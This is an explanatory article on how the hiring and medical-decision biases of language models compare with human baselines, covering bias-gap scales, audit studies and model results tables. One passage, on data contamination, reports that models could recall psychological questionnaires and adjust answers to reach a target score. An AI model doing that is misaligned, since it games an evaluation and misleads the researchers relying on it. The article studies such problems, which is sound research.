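# Comparing the allocation biases of language models with those of human decision-makers

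## What it means to compare a model's bias with a human one

Details that ought not to matter, such as the name on an application, can affect who gets a job interview, a hospital bed or a donated kidney. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have measured such biases in people for decades. They have recently begun testing large language models on similar cases. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text how to continue and answer it. Companies already use them to screen job applicants and give medical advice, so it matters whether a model is biased in the same direction as people, and how strongly. The answer depends a good deal on which people the researchers chose for the comparison and what those people were doing.

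Suppose a firm has an apprenticeship to fill, and a single page describes an applicant's school grades and hobby and includes a few lines of cover letter. A researcher gives the page to 100 people and asks whether the firm should invite the applicant to an interview. Half of them, chosen at random, see the name Anna Wagner at the top, and the other half see Ayse Sahin. Nothing else differs. The researcher then sends each version to a language model 50 times, in a new conversation each time.

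The people and the model are given a *vignette*, a short written case that calls for a decision, in which one detail can change while the rest stays fixed. The people's decisions form the *human baseline*. This is a *matched comparison* because both get the same case, question and answer options.

Suppose 30 of the 50 readers invite Wagner and 25 of the other 50 invite Sahin. The *bias gap* is the difference in how often a decision favours one group over another when the cases are otherwise identical, here 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points in favour of the German name. For the model the sum is the same, except that the percentages count repeated answers from one system. If the model's gap is larger than the human one, the model *amplifies* the bias; if it is about equal, smaller or of opposite sign, the model *reproduces*, *reduces* or *inverts* it. In invented figures:

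| | Invites Wagner | Invites Sahin | Bias gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | +10 | (baseline) |
| Model 1 | 66% | 44% | +22 | amplifies |
| Model 2 | 60% | 50% | +10 | reproduces |
| Model 3 | 56% | 54% | +2 | reduces |
| Model 4 | 52% | 58% | −6 | inverts |

A model with a gap of −10 would treat the two applicants as unequally as the people do, but to the other applicant's disadvantage, so inverting is not a stronger form of reducing. A real study of this size could not support any of the verdicts in the table. With 50 readers per version, the human gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and the model's gap has its own error. "Amplifies" is a claim about the difference between two gaps, so a researcher has to test that difference. It is not enough for one gap to be statistically significant and the other not.

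### When the choice of scale decides the verdict

The four invented models invite applicants about as often as the people do. Suppose a more lenient model invites 90% of Wagners and 80% of Sahins. Its gap is 10 percentage points, the same as the human gap, so by this measure it reproduces the human bias. If a researcher uses ratios instead, the model reduces the bias, because Wagner's chance is 60/50 = 1.20 times Sahin's with people and 90/80 = 1.13 times with the model. Many papers report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The human odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for Wagner and 50/50 = 1 for Sahin, a ratio of 1.5. The model's odds are 90/10 = 9 and 80/20 = 4, a ratio of 2.25, so by this measure the model amplifies the bias.

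This problem involves no arithmetical mistake, and medical statisticians know it from drug trials, where they ask whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. Andersen (2021) explains in *Absolute vs. relative effects* that if a treatment has an effect and the groups start from different rates, the conclusion about group differences depends on the scale. In a worked example in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, one group's outcome rises from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both rise by 5, but the first doubles while the second rises by a third. Odds ratios add another distortion. They are close to the ratio of the plain rates when the outcome is rare, but they overstate it increasingly as the outcome becomes common, and interview invitations in a vignette study are usually not rare. *Distributional interaction* warns that odds ratios can therefore suggest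 a group difference that the plain ratios do not show.

Percentage points seem the better measure to look at first for allocation decisions, because they count the people who lose something, which here is ten Sahins in every hundred under both the human readers and the lenient model. But a model that invites 99% of people can show almost no gap in points, so it can look fair just because it invites nearly everyone. When people and models say yes at very different rates, a conclusion that holds on only one scale is not very reliable.

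### Four kinds of human baseline

The most direct evidence of what people do comes from field experiments. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, and count the replies to measure the *callback gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of invitation to the next hiring stage. Pager and Western (2012), in *Identifying Discrimination at Work*, value the method because it lets researchers observe discrimination directly in real settings, where victims can seldom document it. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 applications to German firms that had advertised apprenticeships in 2022. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by seven percentage points. This figure supports a causal claim about what those employers did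 in that country and year, but it gives a matched comparison with a model only if the model sees what the employers saw. Employers see each application alongside competing ones and have a real vacancy to fill, and audits that give models paired résumés have to account for this.

Reusing a published vignette study costs less than running a new one, because the wording and the human answers already exist. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 papers, and ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. It measured how closely the models' average answers tracked the human averages using R², which runs from 0 to 1. The best model reached 0.59 on text, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. R² is a useful measure of resemblance, but it can't detect amplification, because a model that doubled every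 human gap would still track the human averages perfectly. A reused baseline also describes only the people who answered at the time. If attitudes have shifted since, a model can seem to reduce a bias that people have partly given up. *CogGym* therefore compared new human answers with the old ones for 15 of the experiments.

Recruiting fresh participants removes the time lag. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 tasks, including choosing scholarship recipients and a hiring committee, to 100 American crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier and now of historical interest, did each task 100 times. On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six differed significantly from the people. Because the researchers control the wording for both people and models, a difference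 is hard to attribute to the materials. But the human results show only how this convenience sample answers a hypothetical question, when nobody spends real money and the ethical point of many tasks is easy to guess.

Records of past decisions show how the relevant people decided when the stakes were real. But a record seldom contains everything they knew, so a difference in outcomes between groups may reflect an unrecorded factor rather than bias. A rare exception comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities voted by secret ballot on foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, so researchers know what information they had. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, report that applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were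 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

### Whether people do what they say in a survey

Eight weeks after sending the applications, Forster and Neugebauer invited the same employers to an online survey with nearly identical applicant profiles, this time openly fictitious, and 480 completed it. In the survey, they did not find the penalty for a Turkish name that they had found in responses to the applications. The difference between the two results was statistically significant, and it remained when they looked only at firms that took part in both.

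Whether a model appears to reduce or amplify human bias can depend on how the human bias was measured. A model that invites applicants with Turkish names three percentage points less often than other applicants would show less than half the bias found in the field experiment, but more than the survey of the same employers found, which was almost none.

Part of the result is probably due to recruiters hiding a preference they know to be improper. But employers who scored low on a scale of wanting to look good also showed no penalty in the survey. The survey and field results also differed on an attribute that recruiters had little reason to be guarded about. Applicants who had dropped out of college did slightly, though not significantly, better than other school-leavers in the field, but five points worse in the survey. This may be because survey respondents don't have to commit the time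 and money that a real invitation requires.

Survey answers matched real decisions more closely in the Swiss comparison. In 2014 Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed citizens of the municipalities that had held the votes. When respondents saw two applicants side by side in a table, the survey estimates were on average within two percentage points of the real effects. When they read about one applicant at a time, the format closest to the original leaflet, the origin penalty was indistinguishable from noise. Many of these respondents seem not to have been trying, since 72% of them accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those shown the paired tables. Even the best design underestimated the rejection rate, predicting 21% when voters had rejected 37% of applicants. A survey can therefore estimate the size of a gap accurately and still get the overall rejection rate wrong, which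 is another instance of the problem with scales.

The evidence for physicians looks more encouraging. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, cites evidence that doctors' answers to written cases generally match what they do with simulated patients, although seeing an actor who follows a script is still different from working on a crowded ward. Other designs fall between a survey and a field study. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) had employers rate résumés they knew were hypothetical, but promised to use the ratings to match them with real job seekers, so careless or insincere answers could lead to worse matches. On present evidence, a claim that a model is fairer than recruiters needs a field baseline, because a survey of recruiters supports only the narrower claim that the model answers a questionnaire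 differently.

### Other hazards of matching

The comparison also depends on which people supply the human answers. Hainmueller and colleagues repeated one of their paired designs with students and staff of a university in Zurich. The origin penalty for Turks and Yugoslavs disappeared, one appeared for Germans and Austrians, and the worst estimate differed from the voters' behaviour by 28 points. Similarly, crowdworkers' answers can show what the public thinks of an allocation, but they are not evidence of how professionals such as recruiters or transplant surgeons allocate.

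A hundred people differ in upbringing, opinion and mood, so the spread of their answers can be used to estimate how the population they come from would answer. A hundred answers from one model, however, show only how that model responds to that prompt under those settings. Analysing the model's answers as if each came from a separate participant makes chance findings look more reliable than they are. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this pseudoreplication. Even with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time, according to *GYROval* (2026). With fewer than about five models, Lin would treat the results as describing only those models.

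A model also tends to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Wu and colleagues found repeated answers so sharply peaked that they asked the models to write out a whole distribution of responses instead. In the tasks of Arunasalam and colleagues, 70% of people paid $2.50 extra to buy a battery from a shop that does not sell customer data, while all six models did so every time. A slight preference can therefore produce a gap of 100 percentage points in a model's answers to one vignette, whereas the same preference among people would change only a few people's choices. Averaging over many differently worded cases gives a fairer estimate, especially since a change as trivial as the label on an answer can shift a model's choice.

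An average can also hide differences between people. A ten-point gap among human decision-makers may mean that everyone is slightly biased or that one person in ten discriminates every time. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of health-care research, describes a study in which only a minority of nurses let non-clinical details affect their decisions, but did so strongly enough to shift the whole group's results. Repeated answers from one model cannot show this kind of variation between individuals, so a model that reproduces the nurses' average gap may not resemble any actual nurse.

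The model may also have been trained on the human study itself, since published vignettes and their results are part of the text from which models learn. The 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) could recall the items of well-known psychological questionnaires, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that recognises a famous bias experiment might repeat the published human result or give the answer it has learned to associate with lack of bias, and either would mislead. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) offers a simple check, which is to give the model the reference and the claim without the data, ask for the effect size, and flag the study if the answer is very close to the published value. Lin advises rewording old items to see whether the answers change.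 Neither check is complete, since a model may have learned the gist of a finding without being able to state the number.

### What people do, what they endorse, what the rules require

Even if the human gap has been estimated correctly, whether a model should match it is a separate question. The terms "amplify" and "reduce" describe a model's bias relative to what people do. People may endorse something different on reflection, and the law or a professional guideline may require something different from both. In medicine, the answer that experts or guidelines judge correct, as distinct from what practitioners do, is called the *reference standard*.

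The German study contains a version of each yardstick. In the field, employers favoured German names by seven points. In a survey, they showed no preference, though survey answers are only a rough stand-in for considered judgment. The law forbids ethnic discrimination in hiring outright. The Swiss voters imposed their penalty under a constitution that prohibits discrimination by origin. Calling a model "human-like" in either setting therefore does not mean that it is fair.

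American regulators use a four-fifths rule, which treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. The invented human decision-makers in the opening example would pass, at 50/60 = 0.83, and Model 1 would fail, at 44/66 = 0.67. But the rule is only a screening device, and an employer who marks applicants down because of their ethnicity breaks American law whatever the ratio. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who work for a staffing firm subject to both American and EU rules, note in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that the European Union's AI Act instead lists systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk.

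In matters of taste, copying the human average is the wrong aim for another reason. Arunasalam and colleagues argue that if 60% of people would buy the greener product, an assistant should find out what its own user wants rather than buy that product 60% of the time. This argument is persuasive for shopping, but it does not carry over to allocating a kidney or a job, where the person affected by the decision is not the one giving the instructions.

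### Whether less bias means better decisions

Much of the research assumes that a model with a smaller bias gap is a better decision-maker. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) dispute this for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a norm of reasoning. They distinguish these from social stereotypes, such as linking men with philosophy. For example, most people prefer a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality, though the two are identical. Dentella and colleagues argue that the wording may carry information, since a physician may choose the hopeful phrase based on what other treatments can offer, and that such shortcuts often serve people well.

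Their second argument is that removing a cognitive bias doesn't make a system neutral, because somebody has to choose a norm to replace it, and people disagree about the norm. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve into one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction drives on, but removing that bias requires somebody to decide what the car should do instead.

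This argument is good within the limits the paper itself sets. The paper accepts a broad consensus that developers should reduce social stereotypes, so the argument does not excuse a model that marks down Ayse Sahin. It applies where the disputed detail is the wording of a choice or the difference between acting and standing by.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the contrary case that models typically exaggerate the biases of the people whose text they learned from, and that training a model to give acceptable answers can hide a bias without removing it. For example, older models that described African Americans favourably when asked directly still assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs. The paper also cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system adopted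 its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was blatant. Because a few models serve hundreds of millions of users, a small bias in one of them could do more harm than a larger bias spread among recruiters who disagree with each other. An applicant rejected by one recruiter can try another firm, but this helps little if that firm uses the same model.

The strongest part of Marin-Llobet and colleagues' case is the argument from scale, which holds even for a model that shows a smaller gap than humans do. Their claim that models typically amplify bias has weaker support. The studies they cite use different tasks and baselines, and many tested models that are now out of use. They also say that most of the biases have persisted or worsened in later models, while Dentella and colleagues cite work in which newer models show less cognitive bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues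 want standards like those for refrigerators, which regulators tighten step by step, so that no generation of models is more biased than the last. It is clear which direction counts as progress for names on a résumé, but for the car and the pedestrians, a regulator would first have to decide which answer is unbiased.

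## Hiring: the same paired résumés for employers and for models

Hiring offers the strongest human baseline for judging a model's bias, because researchers have sent fictitious applications to so many real employers. In the best-known American experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among White Americans, such as Emily, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Résumés with White names drew 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base callback rate of 6.5%.

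Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a larger audit, starting in 2019. They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. A computer drew the schools, past jobs and other details at random, so the two groups were equally qualified on average, though the applications in a pair were not identical. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a callback gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

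The gap varied widely between firms. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Companies that sell or service cars favoured White names by an estimated 4 points, and banks by about 1 point. Firms that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps than firms where many local managers did the calling, perhaps because central offices follow rules more closely.

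### Which human figure to use

Gao and colleagues compare their models with a different figure, a gap of 1.6 points, which they attribute to Kline and colleagues and describe as adjusted for employer and occupation. Such an adjustment should change the gap little, because each company received almost equal numbers of Black and White names. Indeed, when Kline and colleagues separate the influence of firms from that of job titles, the mean gap is 1.96 points.

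Two numbers close to 1.6 appear in the original, but they measure other things. One is the gap for a reference applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé. For an otherwise similar woman, the gap is about 3.0 points. The other, 1.64, is an average across firms from a statistical estimate of how discrimination varies between them. The overall gap of 2.1 points better describes what applicants as a whole experienced.

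Software may also have made some of the decisions in this baseline. Of the 108 companies, 83 ran their hiring websites through an outside provider, and such providers often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues report that the choice of provider explains only 0.1% of the variation in racial gaps between firms. That figure appears to be a decimal error, since the standard deviations they report, 0.59 and 1.85 points, give about 10%. Even at 10%, the choice of provider leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the baseline still measures what employers do with all their software and procedures, which is slightly different from what recruiters do.

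### Fourteen models in the employer's place

Gao and colleagues ran a similar audit on 14 models from eight companies. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the firms in the earlier experiment, and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. After dropping a few incomplete records, they had 24,024 pairs for each model.

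The researchers showed the model one applicant at a time, along with the name of the firm, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement. They instructed it to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance the applicant to a phone interview, answering only "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero so that each model always gave its most likely answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, they also turned off the reasoning these models can do before answering.

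In the table below, a positive gap means the employer or model favoured White or male applicants, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female ones. An asterisk marks a gap that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The models released before 2025 are now of historical interest.

| Model | Released | Share of yes answers | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
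| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
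| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early. They also give GPT-oss-120b a callback rate of 13% in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, which suggests that one of the figures is wrong. Neither problem affects the main pattern, in which only the oldest model favours White names.

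When researchers test 14 models at once, one or two may show a gap by chance. After a correction for this, the race gaps of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant. Five of the nine models from 2025 and 2026 still favour Black names after the correction, by 0.67 to 1.60 points, and the other four show no clear preference. All nine have a smaller gap than the employers' 2.1 points.

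### How 953 and 443 become a gap of 2.12 points

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. These pairs affect both callback rates equally, so the whole gap comes from the 1,396 *discordant pairs*, in which only one applicant got a yes. The White name got the yes in 953 of these and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, gives the 2.12% gap in the table.

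McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such a split. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the White name would win about 698 times out of 1,396. With *b* for the pairs won by the White name and *c* for those won by the Black name, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

A value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so a result of 185.6 practically rules out chance. The formula treats all pairs as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement, so Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of whole advertisements. This gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

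The share of discordant pairs shows how often a model treated the two applicants differently, which the gap does not. GPT-oss-120b favoured the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421, so its gap is close to zero, but these pairs make up almost 12% of the total. If the model's answers are as repeatable as the researchers intended, changing the name changed the outcome in these pairs, in no consistent direction. A rejected applicant might reasonably object to this even though neither group loses on average. Gemma-4-31B has a clear gap in favour of Black names, yet it treated the two applicants differently in only 2.3% of pairs.

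### Whether the oldest model exceeds the employers

Whether GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds that of employers depends on the employer figure used for comparison. Gao and colleagues report that it does, which is true against the figure of 1.6 points. Against the overall gap of 2.1 points, the two are practically equal, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Against the 3.2 points from Boston and Chicago, the model would show less bias than employers.

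The choice of scale also matters, because GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of applicants and the employers contacted only 24%. From its callback rate and its gap, the model must have accepted about 92.1% of the White names and 89.9% of the Black names. Three ways of comparing these rates with the employers' 25.1% and 23.0% lead to three verdicts:

| Measure | Employers | GPT-3.5-turbo | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
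| Difference between callback rates | 2.1 points | 2.1 points | reproduces |
| Ratio of callback rates | 1.09 | 1.02 | reduces |
| Ratio of odds | 1.12 | 1.30 | amplifies |

Kline and colleagues prefer to measure bias as a difference in percentage points, and by that measure GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the employers' bias. But a firm using the model would reject about 10.1% of Black applicants and 7.9% of White applicants, making Black applicants over a quarter more likely to be rejected.

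The conclusions about the later models are firmer. Five of them clearly favour Black names, which reverses the employers' bias on any measure. The estimates for the other four are precise enough to rule out a gap like the employers', so these models reduce the bias. The five still do not treat the two groups equally, and Gao and colleagues say that a screener favouring either group fails that standard.

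### Gender

On average, the employers showed no preference for men or women. Kline and colleagues' estimate was almost exactly zero, and they could rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favour women, and the other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, show no clear preference.

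Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, has the largest gap, at 5.8 points. Its overall callback rate is 25%, so it must have accepted about 22% of the men and 28% of the women. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.79, which just fails the American four-fifths rule. The largest gap among the models from 2025 and 2026 is 2.12 points, for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The employers' average of zero combines strong preferences in both directions. Kline and colleagues estimate that clothing shops favoured women by 6.1 points and wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by 3.4. If all these firms adopted the same model, women might lose an advantage in one industry and gain one in another. Gao and colleagues give only averages over all advertisements, so their results do not show whether a model treats a clothing shop differently from a wholesaler.

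Bias can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Employers penalised Black women 1.4 points more than Black men. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to Black male names. A racial gap averaged over men and women, like the one in Gao and colleagues' table, could hide such a pattern.

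### What the change between generations can prove

Gao and colleagues suggest that the oldest model learned a preference for White names from its training text. In their account, post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, pushed newer models past neutrality, and better methods have since begun to bring them back. This explanation is plausible, but the audit does not test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after post-training, and the audit included only finished assistants.

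The supposed trend also starts from a single model, and other audits of models from that time found less bias. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that detected no racial or gender bias in a few models, though its résumés differed in more than the name. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gaebler and colleagues that found no significant differences by race or gender for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. The preference for White names may therefore be specific to one version of one model under one prompt, and it would be risky to attribute it to all models from 2023.

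The evidence for a return to neutrality comes mainly from OpenAI's models, whose race gaps go from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But the newest model in the panel, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The gaps of Meta's two Llama models, released four months apart in 2024, differ by almost 3 points. These models also differ greatly in size, and release dates alone cannot separate the effects of size, training text and post-training.

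As further evidence for a common cause, Gao and colleagues say that models favouring White names also tend to favour men. In their figures, the correlation between the two gaps is only about 0.3 across 13 models, and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap and no clear racial one. If post-training shifted both preferences together, the later models should show some sign of it.

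### A one-word answer and a recruiter's job

The audit's prompt left out most of what recruiters work with. It listed no duties or required skills, so the model had to infer the job's requirements from the job title and the firm. It also set no limit on the number of interviews and did not require the model to compare applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo could therefore approve interviews for 91% of applicants, which a recruiter with only a week of interview slots could not do.

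The yes-or-no format can also hide or exaggerate a preference. Suppose a model's probability of answering yes is 90% for a résumé with a White name and 80% for the same résumé with a Black name. At temperature zero, the model gives its most likely answer, which is yes for both, so the pair adds nothing to the measured gap. If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the model answers yes to the first and no to the second, even though the difference is smaller. The size of the measured gap therefore depends on how many applicants have probabilities near 50%, as well as on how much the name changes the probability.

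Roy and colleagues tested the effect of the answer format. They gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs in fields such as law, medicine and education. The models answered in six ways: a pass or fail, a verbal grade, a numerical score, an assessment of each qualification, a choice between two applicants, or a ranking of several. Fifteen specialists checked the job descriptions and whether the résumés meant to be stronger actually were. In general, numerical scores separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. This suggests that Gao and colleagues chose one of the less sensitive formats, though it resembles the callback decision.

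Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by name in any of the four models, whether the names signalled race and ethnicity or Indian caste. This is consistent with the small gaps in the larger audit, because a study of this size could easily miss them. A one-point difference between two groups would be only about two résumés in 210.

Roy and colleagues found that when the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one they chose. They also cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which position preferences and ties were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

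A common precaution is to present every pair in both orders and average the results. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) does this with 18 models. It compares an anonymised résumé that hints at the applicant's background, for example by listing Tamil as a language, with a neutral version that has the same qualifications. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a fair model should average 0.5 over both orders.

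Averaging over both résumé orders removes the effect of order from the measurement, but not from a firm's hiring decisions. A model might pick the first of two equally good résumés 70% of the time, whatever the names. Over both orders, each applicant wins half the time, and the model gets a perfect score for fairness. But if a firm's software lists applicants alphabetically by surname, Ayse Sahin always comes before Anna Wagner, and the model picks Sahin 70% of the time and Wagner 30%, a gap of 40 points without any preference about names. A firm can prevent this by shuffling the order or by scoring each applicant separately.

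### Recruiters and models on the same candidates

In *Computer says 'no'*, an early hiring audit of a chatbot, Lippens (2023) followed the method of correspondence audits and had ChatGPT rate fictitious applicants in 34,560 combinations of a vacancy and a CV. Ratings can reveal small preferences, but a difference in ratings cannot be compared directly with a callback gap because it does not show who would have been invited. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for a decision, but their human figures come from employers who saw other applications in other years.

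A matched comparison would give recruiters and models the same résumés. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, note that earlier comparisons of recruiters with AI tools often relied on observational data or tested the two in different settings. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), they propose a design that would avoid these problems, but so far they have carried out only the part that tests the model. The audits by Gao and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues did not have recruiters decide on the same résumés either. On this evidence, a claim that current models are fairer than recruiters rests on comparing two separate experiments.

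Hoffmann and colleagues ran only the model half of this comparison. They built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining every level of skill, experience, price, reputation and other attributes with a European male, European female or Arabic male first name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, estimated the chance of hiring the freelancer on a ten-point scale for each of the 172,800 combinations. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in its scores.

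Names had very little effect on average, while too little experience or a lack of past projects on the platform hurt applicants much more. But the weight of such qualifications varied with the applicant's apparent gender and ethnicity. In a hypothetical example, extra experience might raise a man's score by one point and a woman's by half a point, while a good reputation might raise a woman's score by one point and a man's by half a point. The average gap between men and women could then be zero even though the model weighed their qualifications differently. If recruiters rated a sample of the same profiles, researchers could compare the recruiters' weights with the model's, as well as the average gaps.

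Real applicants' scores can differ by race even when a model doesn't see their names, a problem that name-swapping experiments leave out by design. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, ran nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real applicant-job pairs after removing names and other personal details. With GPT-4o, now an old model, 68.5% of White applicants and 65.9% of Black applicants scored at or above the model's median score. With Llama 4 Maverick, 56.9% of White applicants and 53.7% of Black applicants did.

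The applicants differed in education and experience, so these gaps of 2.6 and 3.2 points don't isolate bias as paired résumés do. They could reflect real differences in qualifications, or details that stand in for race. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing the models with its own product. Still, the figures show that a model can select White applicants more often overall even if it slightly favours Black names when everything else is equal. A firm that wants to know how its hiring will change needs both paired-résumé tests and overall selection rates.

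The comparison leaves out other characteristics, including age. Employers in the audit by Kline and colleagues contacted applicants over 40 slightly less often than younger ones, by 0.6 percentage points. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so they did not test whether models share this bias. The omission matters in practice because, as they note, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against older workers, as well as against Black applicants and women.

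A direct test on recruiters would have to be large. If recruiters invited about 24% of applicants, as the American employers did, researchers would need roughly 6,500 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.1-percentage-point gap. Having recruiters judge matched pairs might reduce that number. The bigger problem is that recruiters who know they are in a study may hide a bias, as some of the German employers probably did when surveyed.

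## Doctors, trainees and chatbots judging patients of different race and sex

Medical researchers have come closer than hiring researchers to giving people and models the same cases, because they can reuse the many published vignette experiments on doctors. Two early studies did so in 2023 and 2024. The models they tested are now out of date, but both studies show how a human baseline can mislead.

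*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard on 19 vignettes from cardiology, emergency medicine, rheumatology and dermatology. The original researchers had written the vignettes so that a patient's race, sex or social status should not affect the right care. In May 2023, Kim and colleagues entered each vignette into both chatbots, varying these details, and kept the first answer. The table shows three of the questions, with the paper's labels for the chatbots. Thrombolysis uses a drug to dissolve blood clots, and isotretinoin is a strong acne medicine.

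| Question | Clinicians | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does heart disease explain the chest pain? | "Very likely" from 43 of 108 shown a Black man and 33 of 112 shown a White man | Likely for Black men, White men and White women, unlikely for the rest | Likely for all except Hispanic men, whom it could not assess |
| Should he or she get thrombolysis? | Yes from 52% for a Black man and 48% for a White man | Yes for White men only; uncertain for Black and Hispanic women | Unable to assess anyone |
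| Is isotretinoin the first choice for severe acne? | Yes from 43% for men, 24% for women, 37% for transgender men and 34% for transgender women | First for men only | First for men and transgender men |

The chest-pain answers come from *Implicit Bias Among Physicians and Its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions* (Green, Carney and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed 220 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Boston and Atlanta. The residents were significantly more inclined to attribute the pain to heart disease when the photograph showed a Black man. They also chose thrombolysis slightly more often for him, but the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. Kim and colleagues give the counts as 114 of 220 and 106 of 220, which cannot be right because only 108 residents saw the Black patient.

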